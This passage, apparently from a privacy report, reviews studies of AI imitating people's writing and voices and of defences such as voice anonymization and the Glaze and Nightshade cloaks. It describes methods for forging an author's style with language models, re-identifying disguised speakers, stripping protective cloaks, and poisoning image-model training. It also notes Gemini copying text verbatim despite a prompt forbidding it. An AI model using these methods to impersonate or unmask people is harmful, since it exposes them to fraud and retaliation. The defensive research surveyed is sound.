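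These results are weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was already old when the study came out. The test may also have been harder than a real forgery, because every imitation within a genre was a rewrite of the same text, written by one other person, and traces of that person's style may have survived.

Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025), in *Masks and Mimicry*, had much more success with freely available models, most of them smaller than GPT-4o. They had the models rewrite fan fiction by hundreds of people in the style of five prolific authors. The highest success rate against their verifier, a neural network called BigBird, was 78%, for one author. The average was 50% with one model and 55% with a larger one. They also tried hiding an author, which is easier, and the best methods succeeded 92% of the time on celebrities' tweets and 83% of the time on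 fan fiction. BigBird performed fairly well until a paraphrasing program had reworded about half of a text.

The choice of verifier probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Alperin and colleagues attacked only one verifier, which compared two passages of about 260 words each. Zeng and Nini's methods typically had about 2,000 tokens of the person's known writing. The fan fiction imitations were also crude in places. A sentence in which a character "was knocked down by Chix's wings" became a first-person outburst beginning "Holy crap". The new version may sound more like the target author, but this would be a poor way to forge a plausible email.

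In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models from late 2025. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with an unusually consistent style. For each reviewer, they gave every model three of that person's reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and asked it to review a different kind of product in the same style. They used LUAR to measure the distance between the new review and the samples, and counted anything below 0.265 as a match.

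Two real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations were on average 0.30 from the target reviewer's writing, and 32.5% of them passed as the reviewer's own. Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 0.38, and 2.5% passed. The other four models' imitations were further from the target than a random stranger's review would be, and at most 1.5% passed.

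Much of Gemini's lead came from copying. With each of two prompts, its imitations contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the samples, although one of the prompts forbade this. The reviewers' own reviews, split into two sets, had only 58 sentences in common. Gemini repeated one reviewer's joke about a bad purchase, replacing only "the Proctor-Silex" with "the off-brand torture device". An analyst with access to the old reviews could find this copying with a text search, but a program that measures only style would miss it.

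In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, the models with stronger reasoning were better at hiding an author's style but worse at copying it.

### Imitating someone from a username

A recent model may not need any writing samples if it learned about the person in training. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the subreddit each one posted in, and had it write two comments in each account's style. They then showed Opus 5.5 these comments and asked who had written them. The table shows how often it named the intended account for at least one of the two.

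| What Opus 5.5 knew about the account | Accounts | Target named |
|---|---|---|
| Rated it familiar and could identify its real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Rated it familiar but could not identify its real comments | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Could identify its real comments but did not rate it familiar | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

The overall rate is therefore 88 out of 565 (16%), and nearly all the successes come from accounts whose real comments the model already recognised.

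This does not show that people would be fooled, because the same model wrote the imitations and judged them. Suppose Opus 5.5 associates an account with two favourite topics and a habit of starting sentences with "Look". It can put all three into an imitation and then recognise them as the judge, even if the account's real comments are much more varied. The judge also only had to name an author, not decide whether a comment was genuine. A good parody would pass the same test, since readers can tell whom it mocks without believing that person wrote it. A fairer test would mix real and imitated comments and ask regular users of the subreddit to tell them apart.

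### Fooling people who know the writer

Several studies have used human judges, mostly in live conversation. In *IMPersona* (2025), people chatted with a model that was imitating someone they knew, then judged whether they had been talking to a human. The best prompted model was judged human in 25% of conversations, and the best fine-tuned model, which could also draw on stored memories of the person's life, in 44%. The fine-tuned model fooled even some close relatives, although certain ways of challenging the models consistently exposed them.

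Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built an imitation of one member of their team from ten years of personal messages. The model looked up relevant messages as it wrote and was not fine-tuned. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with two partners at once and had to pick the real person.

When the judges had to choose between the real author and the system, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When a friend pretending to be the author took his place, they chose the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. With only 20 rounds, the true rate at which such judges pick the real author could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so the system might be almost indistinguishable from him or fairly easy to spot. The experiment also covers only one target, who had an unusually long record of messages.

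The game's format helped the impersonator. Each round had a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to prevent questions that friends could ask in real life, like what one gave another for a birthday.

Wellyanto and colleagues describe another study, the *Individual Turing Test*, in which people ranked possible replies by how likely a particular volunteer was to have written them. The imitations failed to fool the volunteer's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. A customer who has exchanged two emails with the employee is therefore easier to fool than the employee's sister. Fine-tuned models imitated everyday chat style better, while models that looked up old messages did better on personal opinions.

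### Training a model on one author's books

The strongest evidence for fine-tuning comes from literary fiction and non-fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had several language models and graduates of leading writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. Twenty-eight people with the same kind of training as the writers and 516 general readers compared the passages in pairs, without knowing who or what had written each one.

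When the models only had instructions and examples, the expert readers judged the AI passage closer to the author's style than the human imitation in roughly 29% of comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, this rose to 74%, and the figure among general readers was 80%. The fine-tuned model imitated the author's style better than the human imitators did for 29 of the 30 authors tested this way.

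Fine-tuning also made the AI prose much harder to detect. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The authorship verification methods that rejected GPT-4o's imitations partly for their machine-like wording might therefore do much worse against a fine-tuned model, though Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test any. Training the model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

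However, the fine-tuned model's writing was compared only with other imitations. A reader who finds its passage more like Margaret Atwood than a graduate's attempt might still be able to tell it from real Atwood. The imitated authors had also published whole books, while the employee has a blog and some forum posts.

### Withholding text

If the employee stops publishing, a forger will have less of her writing to copy. This gives her limited protection, because a forger often needs only a little text. Alperin and colleagues tested imitations of five authors and found an average success rate of 46% using one story by each author, 61% using three, and 51% using all the stories they had, which was four to eight per author. Four of the five were easier to imitate from three stories than from the full set.

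Chakrabarty and colleagues also found almost no link between the amount of an author's text and how well the model imitated it. But the cheapest fine-tuning run for a single author cost $25, which implies that even the smallest training set held nearly 900,000 tokens. Their result suggests that a novelist gains nothing by holding back one book, but it doesn't show how well fine-tuning works on a few dozen blog posts.

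It helps more to have published almost nothing. Opus 5.5 could not recognisably imitate any of the 149 accounts that it had no knowledge of and could not identify. A forger would need samples of such a person's writing, which a stranger may not have. But the employee's company has her emails, and everyone she has messaged has some of her writing.

### Varying one's style

Gupta and Ishihara found some evidence that writing less consistently makes a person harder to imitate. The more alike a reviewer's writing samples were, the closer the models' imitations came to them. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude, and statistically significant for every model except DeepSeek. Switching between several styles might therefore help. Reviewers whose style differed more from other people's were not reliably easier or harder to imitate, so adopting a blander style may not help.

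Part of this link may come from how success was measured. A text's average distance to scattered samples is larger than its average distance to tightly clustered samples with the same centre, even if the text imitates both equally well. All 100 reviewers were unusually consistent, and nobody in the experiment varied their style on purpose.

If the employee varies her style widely from one email to the next, colleagues and software will have more trouble spotting a forgery. They may also doubt messages that she did write.

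### Text that is hard to learn from

A writer might instead try to publish text that people can read but that a model learns badly. None of the imitation experiments above tested this. Someone can make small changes to a recording or picture that people barely notice, but readers can usually see a change to a word. Invisible characters are an exception, but anyone preparing the text for a model can delete them. Odd spellings or scrambled phrases would survive this step more often, but they would annoy readers.

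Even text that disrupted training would not necessarily stop a model from imitating a writer from examples in its prompt. In Gupta and Ishihara's test, the models read three reviews and then wrote a fourth, without training on the reviews. To prevent this kind of imitation, the text would have to be hard for a model to read but easy for people, and a person could always retype it for the model.

### Writing that a model has already learned

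All three approaches affect only what a person publishes from now on, not what models have already learned. If the employee changes her style next year, a model can still copy her old one, and colleagues who remember it may find the forgery more convincing than her real emails. Hard-to-learn text has the same limitation, because her earlier posts were easy to learn from.

Copyright is unlikely to help much either. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) notes that the law does not protect style as such. In that study, fine-tuning also led expert readers to favour AI imitations.

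The employee has more control over whether people act on a forgery. Her colleagues could agree to confirm any unusual request through a separate channel before acting on it. Asking her about something she and a colleague did together is another good check, provided neither has ever written about it, because a system like the one Wellyanto and colleagues built can search ten years of messages for the answer.

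## Hiding who is speaking in a recording

Suppose a journalist reads the employee's complaint and asks her for a recorded interview. The company could compare the interview with her conference talk, which is still online, and with any meetings it has recorded. To stay anonymous, she now has to hide her voice as well as her way of expressing herself.

### How a machine recognises a speaker

A speaker recognition program turns each recording into a voice embedding, a list of numbers like the author embeddings used for text. To test whether a suspect is the speaker in an unknown recording, the program averages the embeddings of the suspect's known recordings and compares the average with the embedding of the unknown one. It reports a match if their similarity passes a set threshold.

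A strict threshold misses more true matches, and a loose one produces more false matches. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the percentage of same-speaker pairs missed equals the percentage of different-speaker pairs wrongly matched. Suppose a program compares 1,000 pairs of recordings by the same person and 20,000 pairs by different people. If its equal error rate is 5%, it misses 50 of the 1,000 true matches and reports 1,000 false ones. More than half of the matches it reports are therefore wrong. A program with a rate of 50% does no better than guessing, so a higher rate means a better disguise.

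The rate also shows how much a match is worth as evidence. At that threshold,

likelihood ratio of a match = (1 − equal error rate) / equal error rate

This gives 19 for a rate of 5%, 3 for 25% and 1 for 50%. If 17 members of staff are equally likely to have given the interview, a match raises the probability that the employee gave it from 6% to 54% at a rate of 5%, but only to 16% at a rate of 25%. A very high similarity score is stronger evidence than a bare match.

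### Replacing the voice

Most voice anonymization systems take a recording apart, change the part that identifies the speaker and put it back together. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe an older system, B1, that shows the steps clearly:

1. One program converts the recording into a description of the speech sounds, another tracks the pitch, and a third computes the speaker's embedding.
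2. The system finds the 200 voices in a collection that are least like the speaker's, picks 100 of them at random and averages their embeddings.
3. A synthesiser generates a new recording from the original sounds, the original pitch and the averaged embedding.

The words stay the same, but the timbre, or colour of the voice, now belongs to nobody in particular.

Simple pitch shifting changes far less. It makes the whole recording higher or lower but keeps the speaker's accent, timing and sentence melody, and an analyst who guesses the size of the shift can reverse it. The nearest equivalent in recent tests is B2, which uses no neural network and moves the resonances of the vocal tract by a random amount in each recording. According to *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), B2 raised the equal error rate from 0.9% to 2.1% for men and only from 10.5% to 12.9% for women. B2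 also damages the speech enough that, in the 2026 edition of the tests, transcription software got 10% of the words wrong, compared with 2% on untouched speech.

B1 did little better than B2, at 7.5% for men and 10.9% for women, because its description of the speech sounds still contains traces of the speaker. A newer system, B5, works in a similar way but rounds each sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list, which removes much of what identifies the speaker. Its rates were 33% for men and 36% for women.

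A more drastic method is to have a synthetic voice read out an automatic transcript.

### The VoicePrivacy Challenges

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from the VoicePrivacy Challenges, contests held every two years since 2020. Teams build systems that hide the speaker of each recording while keeping the words and, since 2024, the emotion. In 2024, 13 teams submitted 36 systems.

The organisers measure privacy by the equal error rate of an attacking program. They measure usefulness by how many words transcription software gets wrong and by how often another program recognises whether the speaker sounds neutral, sad, angry or happy. The privacy test uses audiobook recordings by 40 readers, and the attacker has samples known to come from 29 of them.

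The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), a doctoral thesis by Pierre Champion, distinguishes several grades of attacker. An "ignorant" attacker doesn't know the recording has been processed. A "lazy-informed" attacker runs the suspect's known samples through the same system before comparing them. A "semi-informed" attacker also retrains the recognition program on processed speech, but doesn't know the exact settings used for each recording. An "informed" attacker also knows those settings. Champion considers the semi-informed attacker the most realistic, because a tool that anyone can use to hide their voice is also available to attackers.

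*The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2025) compared these attackers on the same systems. The table gives equal error rates in percent for six of the systems. The first three columns of figures use the challenge's own recognition program, and the last gives the best result from any of the researchers' attackers. The challenge's program had an equal error rate of 4.6% on untouched speech.

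| System | Ignorant | Lazy-informed | Semi-informed | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3: phonetic transcript, invented voice | 47.4 | 45.7 | 27.3 | 17.4 |
| B4: sound rebuilt by an audio language model | 47.8 | 49.5 | 30.3 | 14.5 |
| B5: rounded sounds, original pitch | 49.1 | 48.7 | 34.3 | 22.5 |
| T8-5: random mix of voice conversion and read-out transcripts | 45.5 | 48.2 | 40.9 | 22.8 |
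| T25-1: style borrowed from another speaker | 48.8 | 49.5 | 39.8 | 24.1 |
| T10-2: audio codec with a separate speaker identity | 36.2 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 14.4 |

Nearly every system almost completely defeats an attacker who doesn't know the recording has been disguised. Running the known voice samples through the same system barely helps the attacker, but retraining the speaker-recognition model on disguised speech helps a great deal against most systems.

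In the last row, the challenge's program does worse after retraining. Tomashenko and colleagues say the likely reason is that the developers of T10-2 did not process the attacker's training recordings as the rules required, which can weaken the attacker and make the disguise look better than it is. The best attacker in that row had never trained on T10-2's output.

The highest rate in the 2024 contest was 49.5%, against a semi-informed attacker. The system that achieved it, T8-1, has a synthetic voice read out an automatic transcript.

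### How far better attackers lowered the rates

The organisers then held a contest for attackers. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, report that 11 teams submitted 55 sets of results against seven systems, including the six in the table. The best attackers lowered the equal error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points, which was 25% to 44% of its original value. The strongest disguises still kept it above 25%. (The later overview of the 2024 contest puts the rates below 20% in its conclusion, but at 20% or more in its discussion of the results.)

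The winning attackers used ordinary methods. Against six systems, the best one adapted an existing recognition program to the processed speech. Against T8-5, the best one combined several sets of training data and added a better method of scoring the comparisons (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024, *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference*).

Bakari and colleagues went further mainly by starting from WavLM, a model trained on much more speech. Part of the protection measured in 2024 therefore existed only because the challenge's attacker was weak. They also found that this attacker was not fully trained under the official settings. Panariello, Meyer and colleagues looked for the same problem in published work in *The Risks and Detection of Overestimated Privacy Protection in Voice Anonymisation* (2025). In the worst case, poor training of the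 attacker had led to a 74% overestimate of privacy protection.

The 2026 challenge uses a stronger attacker. In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues first train it on about 9,000 hours of speech that other software has converted into different voices, then adapt it to each system. Against this attacker, B3 scored 17%, B4 14% and B5 21%. The test differs slightly from the 2024 one because it also includes pairs made up of a man and a woman, but these rates are very close to those of Bakari and colleagues' best attackers, so they are probably a better guide than the 2024 results. A match at these rates multiplies the odds by about four to six.

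Some people can also be badly protected even when the average is good. Šterns, Drossos and colleagues (2026) examined individual recordings from leading 2024 systems. Even with an equal error rate of 48%, the worst-protected recordings revealed one bit of information, which doubles the attacker's chance of picking the right person. Protection can also differ between men and women. One 2024 system, T17, had an equal error rate of 34% for women and 20% for men, while another, T33-2, had 24% for women and 37% for men.

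### Rhythm, accent and words

Replacing the timbre of a voice leaves the speaker's other traits unchanged, such as how long they hold each vowel, where they pause, how their pitch moves and which accent they have. To test how well these traits identify a speaker, Bakari and colleagues converted over a million recordings into other people's voices while keeping the original timing, then trained a program to recognise the original speakers. Because timbre was now misleading, the program had to rely mostly on the other traits.

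The special training helped attackers who had not retrained on the anonymization system's output. For a lazy-informed attacker using WavLM, the equal error rate against B4 fell from 44.5% to 32%. It made little difference to attackers who did retrain, probably because they had learned the same cues from the processed speech. The results don't show how much rhythm, accent and style each contribute, and some timbre may have survived the conversion.

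Two of the 2026 baselines allow a more direct comparison. Both transcribe the speech and resynthesise it in an invented voice. BM2 keeps the length of each sound and randomly alters the pitch and loudness. BM3 passes only the transcript to its synthesiser, which generates everything else. The table shows the equal error rates, in percent, that Miao and colleagues report for audiobook readers in four languages.

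| Language | Untouched | BM2: timing and altered pitch kept | BM3: transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 7.5 | 16.6 | 46.5 |
| Spanish | 4.9 | 10.0 | 45.7 |
| German | 11.4 | 12.1 | 47.3 |
| English | 4.8 | 8.5 | 22.7 |

BM2 gives German speakers almost no protection. Since it already scrambles pitch and loudness, much of the leak probably comes from timing.

The English result for BM3 is the most worrying, because the output keeps no timing or pitch from the original recording. The attacker was probably relying on the words. Recordings of one audiobook reader can come from the same book and share its names and vocabulary, so this leak may be larger here than in everyday speech. The higher rates in the other three languages may overstate the protection, since the attacker was trained mainly on English speech.

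An interview is more personal than an audiobook because the speaker chooses the words. *SPARC* (2026) notes that a transcript keeps the speaker's vocabulary, syntax, conversational habits and discourse markers (words such as "well" and "I mean"). The employee would have to rewrite these just as she rewrote her complaint.

The challenges test one utterance at a time, usually a sentence or two, but evidence adds up over a recording as it does over a series of posts. Five independent matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would give a combined ratio of 3⁵ = 243. Real matches partly repeat the same evidence, so the true ratio would be lower. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* confirms that pooling utterances helps the attacker, especially one who has retrained on processed speech.

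### What the disguise costs

Removing a speaker's rhythm and melody also removes much of the emotion. The table below gives the organisers' own 2024 figures for three systems that followed the rules, so its rate for T8-5 differs slightly from the one above. Random guessing among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time.

| Version | Equal error rate, semi-informed attacker | Words transcribed wrongly | Emotions recognised |
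|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| T9: blend of several voices | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| T8-5: random mix | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| T8-1: transcript read out | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

T8-1 kept the words fairly well but almost none of the emotion, and the program recognised practically none of its sad recordings as sad. If the employee's voice breaks when she describes how her manager treated her, listeners will still hear a calm voice. *DiffAnon* (2026) proposes a system that lets users choose how much of the original intonation to keep in each recording, but keeping more still makes the speaker easier to recognise.

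The low word error rates come from clean audiobook recordings. In the 2026 test, the transcript-only system BM3 raised the average word error rate across four languages from 6% to 22%, and the German rate reached 31%. Tomashenko and colleagues also cite work in which anonymization distorted the words of noisy, spontaneous speech. People may still find a recording hard to understand even when its word error rate is low.

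There is less evidence on how well anonymization works for people whose speech is unusual. The main test recordings include few heavy accents and no children or people with speech disorders. Tomashenko and colleagues mention research on disordered speech in which anonymized recordings remained intelligible and useful for diagnosis, but a general-purpose tool may not achieve this. Using a synthetic voice to read out an automatic transcript is particularly risky for these speakers. If the software mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", the synthetic voice will say "fifty" clearly, and listeners won't suspect a mistake.

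Disguising a voice live is harder still, because the software can't analyse the whole recording first and has to start producing speech before the speaker finishes the sentence. *DarkStream* (2025) uses a short lookahead buffer, which lets it process speech slightly ahead of what it plays. A longer buffer gives more context but delays the conversation. Other live systems use smaller networks that process speech in short chunks. *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (2026) describes a live system that transcribes and resynthesises speech and also removes personal details. A speaker on a live call can't check the transcript before others hear the speech, so recording first is safer when possible.

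### What protection a speaker can expect

A casual listener who doesn't know the employee is unlikely to recognise her once software has replaced her voice. Evidence for this is limited because the 2024 challenge dropped the listening tests used in earlier editions. Colleagues might still recognise her by a favourite phrase or a story they have heard before. She should also check that her tool is meant to disguise her voice from people, because some recent methods deliberately change only what machines detect and leave the voice sounding the same to listeners.

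An automated search with its threshold set at an equal error rate of 20% would return about 20,000 wrong matches from 100,000 stored voices, so one short, well-disguised recording will rarely be enough to identify the speaker, though it can still produce a useful shortlist. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (2025) tested five systems submitted to the US standards agency NIST. With the weakest, the right speaker was among the top 50 candidates 45% of the time. With the best, an attacker did only slightly better than random guessing, though the difference was statistically significant.

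A search for the speaker works much better when other information comes with the recording. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gave 22,024 real speakers invented home locations that matched the census of Rutland, a small English county, because no suitable public data existed. It disguised the voices with B1 and measured how often a semi-informed attacker could find a rule that fitted exactly one speaker. With a single utterance and no other information, the attacker succeeded 38% of the time, which is about what chance would produce. This rose to 72% when the attacker also knew the speaker's small census area and household size. Chance would still have produced only about 38%, so the attacker gained mostly by comparing voices within a much smaller group. The test used an old, weak system and did not check whether the one speaker who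 fitted was the right one. Even so, the employee should not let the journalist introduce her as a former engineer from a particular office.

A determined analyst at her company would have a short list of suspects, hours of their recorded speech and time to retrain a program on the output of whatever tool she used. Voice conversion that keeps her timing would not reliably protect her against this. Her best option is to transcribe the interview, rewrite her answers, correct every transcription error and have a synthetic voice read the result with its own timing. This also removes background noise, such as a station announcement that would show where she was.

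She should pick a stock voice that many other people use. If a tool gave her a unique voice and reused it every time, anyone could link her recordings, even without knowing who she was. A written statement would not involve her voice at all. However, her conference talk is still online, and anyone can use it to copy her real voice.

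## Adding hidden noise so that a voice or an art style cannot be copied

A forger with a copy of the employee's voice could make her seem to say things she never said. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fraudulent call in which scammers impersonated a chief financial officer and persuaded an employee to transfer $25 million.

Voice-cloning models that anyone can download can closely match a speaker from a few seconds of speech. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these models. The copies improved quickly as the sample grew to about 8 to 12 seconds, and after that only the stronger models gained much. A 20-minute talk contains about a hundred samples of that length.

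Cloaking changes a recording or picture in ways that people barely notice, so that a model trained on it or prompted with it copies it badly. Voice anonymization hides who is speaking, but a cloaked recording of the employee would still sound like her. If the cloak works, a clone made from that recording will sound like someone else or be too distorted to use. Artists cloak their pictures to stop image generators from learning their style.

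### How a cloak works

A cloning model first turns a recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice, then generates new speech from that list. Image generators also convert pictures into numbers. In its simplest form, a cloaking program takes a file x and looks for the small change δ that solves

maximise d(E(x + δ), E(x)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here E is the part of the model that turns a file into a list of numbers, and d is the distance between two such lists. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the limit that keeps the change hard to hear or see. Some programs instead move the list towards a chosen target, such as the list for a painting in another style.

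Tiny changes can have a large effect because the program makes thousands of them and their effects add up. One second of speech at a common quality setting is 16,000 numbers. Suppose a model measures some feature of the voice by adding half of these numbers and subtracting the other half. Changing each number by 0.001 in a random direction would typically shift the total by only about 0.13, because most of the changes cancel out. If the program instead raises every number that is added and lowers every number that is subtracted, the total shifts by 16. Real models are more complicated, but a program with access to one can work out which way to change each number.

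This also makes cloaks fragile. The changes have to be tailored to a particular model, so they may have little effect on a different one, and any processing that disturbs them can make them less effective.

### Cloaks for voices

AntiFake, from 2023, was an early and influential voice cloak. Its developers calculated the hidden noise using several cloning models at once, so that it would be more likely to work against models they had not used.

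*SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified two gaps in AntiFake and similar tools. These tools were designed to stop attackers who give a finished model one sample of the voice, and they fail against attackers who fine-tune a model on a few minutes of speech. The tools can also leave the attacker with clear speech in the wrong voice, which a criminal could still use to hide who is calling.

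SafeSpeech therefore departs from the formula above and adjusts the recording until a stand-in model can reproduce it with very little error. A model fine-tuned on the recording then has almost nothing to learn from it, and produces poor speech that doesn't resemble the speaker. Zhang and colleagues report that this worked across ten speech models and that the changes for one speaker took about 11 seconds to compute.

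Jin and colleagues' independent test is more persuasive because some of their 18 models came out after SafeSpeech. The cloak disrupted most of the models, and running the cloaked recordings through a standard noise remover restored little of the voice. But the remover was designed for background sounds and room echo, so the test is weak evidence that the cloak would withstand a tool made to remove cloaks.

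The hidden noise also has to keep working after a recording is processed. Websites compress uploaded recordings, and a forger can play a file through a loudspeaker and record it again, so *E2E-VGuard* (2025) includes re-recording in its tests. *MUTE* (2026) concentrates the noise in parts of the sound that such processing is likely to preserve.

*Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) reports that speaker recognition still rejected more than 90% of the clones after filtering, a reduction in audio quality or similar simple processing. But the test used one cloning model and four kinds of processing that AntiFake's developers had already used in 2023. Applying the cloak takes one to two seconds per utterance, compared with 3 to 43 seconds for AntiFake, depending on AntiFake's settings.

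*SceneGuard* (2025) adds audible background noise that suits the setting, rather than changes that are hard to hear. This could plausibly work, since Jin and colleagues found that ordinary background noise made many models' clones less faithful. However, about half of the models still got the words right nearly as often as before, and listeners have to put up with the noise.

### Removing a cloak from a voice

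Purification means processing a cloaked file to remove the protective changes before copying it. One common approach adds random noise to drown out the cloak, then uses a model trained on clean speech to reconstruct what the original recording probably sounded like. Too little noise leaves the cloak in place, but too much also removes the details that make the voice recognisable, so the clone sounds generic.

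Fan and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a second step that uses the words in the recording to restore some of the lost detail. This works because a cloak disturbs the sound of the voice but hardly affects the words, so they are still reliable.

The method was tested with 25 speakers, three cloaks and six cloning systems. Without a cloak, each of the 739 clones passed as the real speaker with at least one of two speaker verification programs. The table shows how many passed once the recordings were cloaked. Each cell gives one figure for each program.

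| Cloak | No purification | Best earlier purifier | Fan and colleagues' purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% / 16% | 40% / 45% | 66% / 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% / 11% | 73% / 78% | 75% / 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% / 4% | 66% / 71% | 72% / 83% |

AntiFake held up best, but after purification it stopped only a quarter to a third of the clones. *TTS-Guard* (2026) similarly reports that the same purifier cut AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41%. The remaining protection does little for the employee, because a forger can make several clones and use the best one. In a test, 20 listeners also judged that clones made from purified recordings sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from cloaked ones.

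AntiFake often failed against cloning systems it had not been tuned to, even when the forger did not purify the audio. Between 33% and 46% of clones passed on the two systems of this kind, compared with at most 6% on the four it had been tuned to. A forger who gets a bad clone may therefore only need to try another program.

Purification can also backfire. One older purifier damaged the voices so much that only 4% and 1% of the clones from AntiFake recordings passed, fewer than if the forger had not tried to remove the cloak. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) found a milder effect when attackers tried to clean protected speech before using it to recognise speakers. Most purifiers weakened the protective noise but added distortions that made the attack less effective.

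A designer who knows how the purifier works might try to build a cloak that survives it. Fan and colleagues tried this with AttackVC against one cloning system, with full access to the purifier. More than 80% of the clones still passed one of the verification programs. Fan and colleagues did not test SafeSpeech, so it is unclear how much of its protection would survive the purifier.

### Glaze and Nightshade

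The best-known cloaks for pictures come from the University of Chicago. Glaze, released in 2023, is meant to stop a model from learning an artist's style. According to *UChicago scientists develop new tool to protect artists from AI mimicry*, the program first redraws the artwork in another style, such as cubism, and notes which features change. It then slightly alters those features in the original. People still see the artist's style, but a model trained on the picture learns a different one.

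Nightshade goes further by altering pictures so that a model trained on them associates a word with the wrong thing. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, note that such attacks usually require control of nearly 20% of the training data, which is unrealistic when a model learns from billions of pictures. But only a small fraction of those pictures relate to any one subject, so relatively few altered pictures can corrupt what the model learns about it.

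People had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times by 2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

### Attacks on the picture cloaks

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They took 18 pictures by each of ten artists, cloaked them and fine-tuned an image generator on them, with and without purification. Paid online workers then compared the results with pictures from a generator trained on the uncloaked art, judging quality and how well each picture matched the artist's style.

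Workers would prefer the picture trained on cloaked art half the time if the cloak made no difference, and almost never if it worked well. For Glaze, they preferred it 30% of the time even when the researchers didn't try to remove the cloak, although the tool's original evaluation had implied at most 10%. The rate was probably higher because Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned with a different, widely available program. The best purification method raised the rate for the typical artist to about 40% or more for all three tools.

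The researchers also let the forger try four methods and keep the best result for each picture, as a patient forger could. These results beat the ones from uncloaked art, but the forger had only one try with uncloaked art, so this doesn't show that cloaked art is easier to copy.

The workers were not artists, and an artist might notice flaws they missed. Hönig and colleagues say that most of the artists they approached were reluctant to take part, but argue that ordinary viewers' judgements still matter because those viewers may buy the imitations.

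The team behind Glaze confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 to resist it. They also objected that purification replaces much of the picture with a model's guesses, so it removes some of the artist's style along with the cloak. They found that this problem was worst for textured art and faces. They had first tested their own version of the attack, and later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better pictures.

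*A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argued that another purification method, IMPRESS, worked mainly for famous historical artists, whose styles the model had already learned. Hönig and colleagues' results suggest that this argument does not apply to their own method. Its success rate was 42.2% for the five historical artists and 43.5% for the five contemporary ones, who were unlikely to feature much in the training data.

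Cloaking is least suited to art with flat colours. Glaze's website warns that the changes are more visible on such art, and a forger who removes the cloak damages these pictures least.

Anyone can download these tools, so an attacker can cloak pictures and train a program to recognise the changes and subtract them. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LightShed*, which detected 99.98% of the pictures altered by Nightshade, with no false alarms, and removed the changes effectively. It also worked on Glaze. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests that this is possible because cloaks leave more regular patterns than the pictures themselves do.

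A forger may not need a specialised program. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, found that ordinary image-editing models weakened all six of the picture protections tested. These included Mist and several hidden watermarks, but not Glaze or Nightshade.

Pleimling and colleagues also compared ways of removing Mist's hidden noise from pictures before training an image generator on them. LightShed did poorly, as participants preferred pictures generated from unprotected training data in over 85% of comparisons. When OpenAI's image model had cleaned the training pictures, participants judged more than 80% of the generated pictures to fit the subject better than those generated from unprotected data.

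This result is weaker evidence against the cloak than it seems, because the images were of cats. An image model can redraw a convincing cat while losing the brushwork that identifies a painter, so the result is better evidence about copying subjects than about copying styles. The main study also had only 15 participants.

Knowing about this attack in advance did not help the defenders much. Pleimling and colleagues recalculated the cloaks on 17 photographs of faces to counter one of the editing models, and only about three of the new cloaks resisted that model.

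### Copies that are already public

Once a forger has downloaded a cloaked file, its owner can't strengthen the cloak, while the tools for removing it keep improving. Hönig and colleagues point out that uploading a better-protected version later doesn't solve this, because an archive may still hold the old one. So Glaze 2.1 can protect new pictures better than version 1 did, but it can't improve the protection on copies of older pictures that people already have.

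Both Hönig and colleagues and Fan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get only cloaked files. This assumption favours cloaking, because most artists with a portfolio and most people with public recordings published some of their work before these tools existed.

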